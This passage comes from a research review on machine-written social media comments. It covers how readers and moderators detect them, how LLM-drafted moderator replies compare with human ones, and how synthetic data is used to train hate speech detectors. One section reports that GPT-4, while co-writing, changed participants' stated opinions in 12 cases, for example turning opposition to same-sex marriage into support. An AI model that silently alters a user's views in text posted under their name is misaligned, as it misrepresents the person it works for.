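These figures come from only two people, and nobody rated the comments one at a time, so some of the unnaturalness may have been visible in each comment alone. The software measurements are better evidence that the set matters, because they compare comments with one another.

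The sets were also purely human or purely synthetic, which makes the task easier than on a real site. In Dawkins's test, each group of six tweets mixed three synthetic and three human tweets on the same topic. Readers could compare them but still did badly at identifying the fine-tuned model's tweets. Three synthetic tweets may be too few to show a pattern, and each was generated from a different description of what to argue.

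Some differences also show up only when several comments are read together. The Korean comments by people and by models both averaged 11 words, but the standard deviation was 11 words for people and only 4 for the models. A hundred comments that are all about 11 words long should look odd to anyone who has read a real comment section, even though a single comment of that length would not.

### What a moderator has to go on

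A typical laboratory test shows readers one comment at a time, without a username or history, and the researchers know which model wrote it and how. Moderators seldom know how a comment was written, and it may have come from a fine-tuned model, but they can see many comments together, along with the accounts and posting times. Low scores on isolated comments therefore best describe an ordinary reader scrolling past, and underestimate what a moderator could notice. Logan MacGregor, for example, identified one of the Zurich bots after taking an interest in its account.

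Several short comments from the same account can be judged together as a longer text. If the Korean figures applied independently to every comment, about 3% of people would write five comments without any repeated characters, compared with 54% of models, so a model would be about 20 times as likely as a person to do this. One person's comments are less independent than that, because someone who types carefully once will probably do so every time. The calculation therefore exaggerates the evidence against careful writers, whom people already accuse.

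Searching a whole site is much harder. Go and colleagues ran their detector on 5.24 million comments from Naver, South Korea's leading news platform, and it flagged 108,132, or 2.1%. In their tests, it had wrongly flagged 2.6% of human comments. At that rate it would have flagged about 136,000 even if people had written every comment, so the total is no evidence that any were synthetic. The team then picked out the 27,029 flagged comments with the highest scores and grouped comments by account, which turned up some accounts they suspected of using language models heavily. An account with dozens of high-scoring comments is a better reason to investigate than a single comment, though a person with an unusual style could also trigger the detector repeatedly.

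Searching for similar comments also produces false alarms. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) looks for shared phrases because a search for exact copies misses paraphrases. But among channels on the messaging service Telegram that covered the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, one of the most widely shared phrases was "president donald trump", which shows a common subject and is not evidence of a common author. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, had a similar problem. A simple count of similar posts made large ordinary channels look more suspicious than the planted campaign, because channels that report the same events publish many similar posts. *TeleTwin* had to adjust for how much each channel published.

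*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among fans of romance video games, proposes alerts that combine wording with other evidence. Triggers include a burst of similar posts within six hours, twice the usual share of posts from accounts less than 30 days old, and a single target for more than 70% of the toxic posts. An alert would only prompt a moderator to look. A slow campaign with varied wording could avoid triggering one, while angry fans who had organised themselves might trigger several without using a language model.

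## Fluency and suitability judged apart from authorship

Readers don't need to know who wrote a reply to judge whether it reads well and helps the discussion. That judgment matters to a moderator who is thinking of letting a language model draft replies to members, while a moderator investigating a run of similar comments wants to know who wrote them.

Judgments of quality and authorship often differ. Park's judges found 96% of the synthetic Reddit comments fluent and 71% suitable, but called only 50% of them human. Clumsy text can also pass as human, as when Zheng's annotators took nearly half of the deliberately misspelt Reddit posts for human. In the nine-language study by Wang and colleagues, readers usually identified the author correctly, yet their preferences split about evenly between human and machine-written texts. When they could not clearly tell which was which, they tended to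 prefer the machine-written text.

### Replies from moderators

Regulation Room is a website where the public discusses proposed US federal regulations. Its professional moderators police abuse, but they also ask people for evidence and invite others to join in. Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!*, used instructions based on professional moderation guidelines to have Llama 3, a 2024 model, write replies that ask for evidence or invite participation.

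They then collected 400 replies. Professional moderators had written 100, and Llama 3 wrote another 100 to the same comments. It also wrote 50 replies to comments that the moderators had left alone and 150 to comments from r/changemyview. Five crowd workers rated each reply on properties such as neutrality, clarity and curiosity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. Llama 3's replies did better than the professional ones on every property. Their overall score averaged 0.80, compared with 0.63 for the professional replies to the same comments.

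This advantage disappeared when annotators saw the two replies side by side. Three annotators judged each of the 100 pairs. They chose the professional reply 43% of the time and Llama 3's 41% of the time. They liked both in 15% of cases and neither in 1%.

Jundi and colleagues report the small preference for the professionals as statistically significant, which is hard to accept because two percentage points is only about six answers out of 300. They also excluded an annotator who chose Llama 3's reply in 98 of 100 pairs. Because the order of the replies was random, they inferred that this person was following some superficial feature. That may be right, but a real preference for Llama 3's replies would have produced the same answers. Including this annotator would have raised Llama 3's share to between 55% and 60%. The comparison is therefore better described as a tie that depends on excluding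 this annotator.

Even a tie is a much weaker result for Llama 3 than the one it got in the separate ratings. In those ratings, different people rated the two replies to each comment, so nobody could compare how well the replies dealt with it. Llama 3's replies were also longer, averaging 361 against 263 (apparently in characters), which may have made them seem more thorough. Jundi and colleagues suspect that raters rewarded form over content.

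Two of their examples fit that suspicion. One commenter had argued that viewers would pirate *Game of Thrones* if each episode were expensive. Llama 3's reply called this a "fascinating analysis" and asked what would drive people to pirate the show. It was the model's lowest-rated reply, but it scored 0.5 overall and 0.75 for encouragement. The lowest-rated professional reply scored 0.2. It told someone who had dismissed most food allergies as imaginary that any data on peanut allergies would be useful to the Department of Transportation. The reply was curt, but it asked for data, which the comment lacked.

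The statistical evidence for the suspicion is weaker. The correlation between the overall score and how well a reply addressed problems in the comment was 0.72 for professional replies and 0.57 for Llama 3's. But the correlation with curiosity, which the team counts as a matter of form, fell by almost as much, from 0.62 to 0.48. Llama 3's scores also varied less, which alone would tend to weaken most of the correlations.

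The raters also agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.159 overall, 0.125 for the professional replies and 0.056 for Llama 3's replies on Regulation Room. Jundi and colleagues say the lower figure might mean more disagreement about Llama 3. However, they had first reduced each rating to high or low, so this could be another case of the kappa paradox, with nearly all of Llama 3's ratings high. The averages are more reliable than any one person's rating, since each comes from about 500 ratings. Some of the disagreement may reflect what the raters expect from a moderator or think of AI. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025), which describes a later dataset from the same group, argues for recording such attitudes.

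Training a model to imitate people can make its writing less appealing. In another test, the team fine-tuned a smaller version of Llama 3 on 340 professional replies. Annotators preferred the original model's replies in 50% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in only 16%. In Dawkins's study, fine-tuning on human text made GPT-4o's tweets harder to recognise as machine-written. It may have done the same for these replies, but nobody asked the annotators who had written them.

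Even a rating for authenticity doesn't show whether raters can tell machine-written text from human text. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* compares human scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. According to that 2026 study, raters preferred the model's versions for clarity and excitement, and chose them slightly more often than the human texts for authenticity. Individual raters differed sharply on authenticity. Some clearly favoured the human texts and others the model's.

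### What "constructive" rewarded

Readers can approve of a writing style that also makes them suspect a machine. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) studied replies to Reddit threads containing hostility towards gay people or Muslims. In India and the United States, 52 people wrote constructive comments on their own and 51 wrote them with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote 64 comments by itself. Another 157 people then chose the more constructive comment from pairs that took the same side in the same thread.

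Raters preferred GPT-4's comment to the human one in 74% of 141 comparisons. They preferred comments that people had written with GPT-4 to purely human ones in 64% of 401 comparisons. They also preferred GPT-4's own comments to the co-written ones in 55% of 185 comparisons, but that difference could be due to chance.

People chose GPT-4's comments over human ones by odds of about 2.9 to 1. The paper reports that they were 8.51 times more likely to choose GPT-4's, but that figure counts every choice twice, once as a win for one comment and once as a loss for the other, which squares the odds.

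Shahid and colleagues define a constructive comment as one that balances argument with politeness. In an earlier experiment, they asked people which of two GPT-4 comments was more constructive, a step-by-step argument for a position or an attempt to find a middle ground. People chose the middle-ground comment in 68% of pairs, and GPT-4 chose it in 84% when given the same task.

People also gave different reasons from GPT-4. They most often cited solutions (23% of their reasons) and logic and facts (21%), while GPT-4 most often cited balance (25%) and politeness (24%). A researcher who used GPT-4 in place of human judges would therefore overestimate how much people like an even-handed style.

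GPT-4's comments were longer than the human ones and contained more signs of argument, such as "therefore" and "I think that". Length alone did not explain why they had more of these signs. The instructions probably affected length, since people had to write at least 50 words and GPT-4 could write at most 100.

Shahid and colleagues also report that GPT-4's comments were more readable, but their scores suggest the opposite. They used the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score means harder text. When GPT-4 rewrote people's drafts, the average score rose from about 6 to about 15. The index is unreliable for such short texts, but the scores don't support the claim that the rewrites were easier to read. Judges may have preferred comments that looked like developed arguments, even if they were harder to follow.

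The judges did not have to say who had written the comments. The people who wrote with GPT-4 knew which suggestions came from it. They accepted 62% of the suggestions, but some asked for new versions of others because they were "politically correct" or used "HR-sounding language", and some rejected suggestions as "AI-sounding". Park's judges had named politically correct wording as a sign of a machine, yet a polite and balanced comment could do well when judged on whether it was constructive.

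A comment can also suit its readers but misrepresent the person who posts it. Shahid and colleagues found 12 cases in which GPT-4 changed the opinion a participant had expressed. One Indian participant's comment supported protecting LGBTQ people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4's version supported same-sex marriage. A judge who saw only the finished comment could not have noticed the change.

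### Unrealistic texts that improved a hate speech detector

Researchers also use synthetic comments to train other software, such as hate speech detectors. A detector needs thousands of posts labelled as hateful or not, but real examples are fairly scarce, platforms often delete them, and labelling them is distressing. A language model can produce as many as the researchers want, and the comments don't have to pass as human writing.

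Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*, started with 1,000 real posts and tried to add about 30,000 synthetic ones. They used four small models that were already old by 2024 (OPT, OPT-IML, T5 and Flan-T5). They either fine-tuned each model or showed it three examples, with or without naming the group the post should be about, which gave 16 methods. A classifier trained on the real posts then discarded synthetic texts that did not seem to match their intended label.

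Two specialists with a background in linguistics and experience in hate speech research judged 1,120 of the remaining texts, 70 from each method. They assessed, among other things, whether each text seemed realistic and could plausibly have come from a human. Casula and Tonelli then trained a new detector on each set and tested it on real posts. The table gives some of the results as macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts and has a maximum of 1.

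| What the team added to the 1,000 real posts | Texts judged realistic | Detector's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 0.773 |
| Copies of the same posts | | 0.773 |
| T5, three examples, no group named | 0% | 0.798 |
| T5, fine-tuned, group named | 80% | 0.792 |
| OPT, fine-tuned, no group named | 0% | 0.774 |
| Flan-T5, three examples, no group named | 86% | 0.774 |
| Real posts with random word changes | Not judged | 0.799 |

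Across all 16 methods, realism had almost no relationship with the detector's score (the correlation was about −0.16). T5 gave its best result with texts that the specialists never found realistic, and Flan-T5's most realistic texts barely helped. This does not show that nonsense is better than realistic text, because the margin between T5's methods is small, scores varied by about 0.01 between runs, and OPT's nonsense was nearly useless.

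The comparison is complicated by the amount of text, since T5's unrealistic set included about 15,000 texts labelled hateful, while only about 300 of Flan-T5's passed the filter. Casula and Tonelli found no strong link between the number of texts and the detector's performance, but it could still explain some individual results.

Nonsense text might help train a new detector because the filter kept only texts that the first classifier assigned to the intended label. A meaningless string could pass if it contained words associated with hateful posts. Training on such strings would expose the new detector to those words in many combinations, so it might rely less on the exact phrasing of the original 1,000 posts.

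The random word changes probably worked in a similar way. The researchers replaced words with synonyms and inserted, swapped or deleted words at random. Many of the resulting texts must have been ungrammatical, but they improved the detector slightly more than any of the 16 methods. Combining them with texts from the fine-tuned T5 raised macro F1 to 0.805.

Synthetic YouTube comments from more recent models can also be useful training data even when they seem less natural than human ones. Tripto and colleagues trained software to recognise emotions and tested it on human comments. It scored 0.64 when trained on human comments, 0.63 when trained on comments from single models, and 0.66 when trained on both. Annotators had found the single-model comments much less natural than the human ones.

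### What paraphrasing removed

Fluent paraphrases can also be useful for training even when they lose much of what made the original posts hateful. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 Chat, Mistral and Mixtral paraphrase posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Two annotators with a good knowledge of both hate speech and machine-written text examined the paraphrases.

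The annotators judged the grammar wrong in only 1% to 2% of 3,000 paraphrases. But in a separate set of 500 texts, they correctly identified whether a person or a model had written the text 88% of the time. Three-quarters of that set was synthetic, so labelling every text machine-written would have been right 75% of the time. The published figures are most consistent with the annotators catching about 86% of the synthetic texts and mislabelling about 6% of the human ones. These rates are almost the same as those of Russell's practised readers, who judged whole articles.

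This is good evidence that experienced readers can recognise social media posts that a model paraphrased when given a plain instruction. Some may have been very easy to spot, because in 5% to 14% of the 3,000 paraphrases the models refused the task or described the post instead of rewriting it. Others were recognisable from their wording. One model turned a crude demand to stop something into "kindly halt this conduct", which is grammatical but unlikely in an angry post.

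The annotators also compared the paraphrases with the original posts, half of which were hateful. Almost half of the paraphrases had changed category, mostly from hateful to not hateful. More than a third no longer mentioned the group that the original was about. In the lists of words most typical of hateful posts, words such as "individuals" and "person" replaced the slurs. Some paraphrases became hateful when the original was not. For instance, a sarcastic defence of people protecting their homes became a sincere statement that those people were savage.

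Even so, training on the paraphrases improved detectors' performance on unfamiliar posts. The table shows macro F1 for detectors trained on either the original posts or Mixtral's paraphrases. HateCheck is a set of test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate speech detectors.

| Training texts | Test posts from the same collection | Tweets from another collection | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
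| Original posts | 0.811 | 0.507 | 0.386 |
| All usable paraphrases | 0.754 | 0.687 | 0.665 |
| Paraphrases whose label a classifier confirmed | 0.802 | 0.525 | 0.364 |

The paraphrases kept the labels of the original posts, so many mild texts were still labelled hateful. Removing texts with doubtful labels also removed nearly all the benefit on unfamiliar posts. Casula and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases helped by adding more varied vocabulary. Alternatively, training on mild texts labelled hateful may make a detector more likely to flag any post, which would help on a test where the original detector missed a lot of hate speech.

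Casula and colleagues warn that a detector might learn to associate ordinary words such as "woman" or "homosexual" with hate. On a real forum, it could then flag harmless posts about women or gay people. A higher overall score would not rule this out, so researchers would need to measure false alarms separately for posts about each group.

### Choosing the question

These studies measure different things because their results inform different decisions. Human judges can say whether a post looks real, but only testing the finished detector can show whether the post was useful for training. The table lists the evidence required for some practical decisions.

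| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Whether readers could expose a covert campaign | Authorship judgements, with both hit and false alarm rates |
| Whether a model writes a language well enough | Fluency ratings from native speakers, with no question about the author |
| Whether a model should draft replies for a forum | Suitability, judged by the forum's members in side-by-side comparisons |
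| Whether a model should rewrite someone's comment | Whether that person agrees with the new version |
| Whether synthetic posts can train a detector | The detector's results on human posts from other sources, including false alarms for each group |

A forum's rules also determine whether its moderators need to establish who wrote a comment. If the forum bans machine-written comments, they need evidence of authorship, and even a fluent machine-written comment that everyone liked breaks the rule. If members mainly object to vague or repetitive comments, moderators can remove those without deciding who wrote them. Under that kind of rule, moderators would have judged Jenny Campbell's careful replies on whether they helped, and she would not have had to prove that she wrote them.
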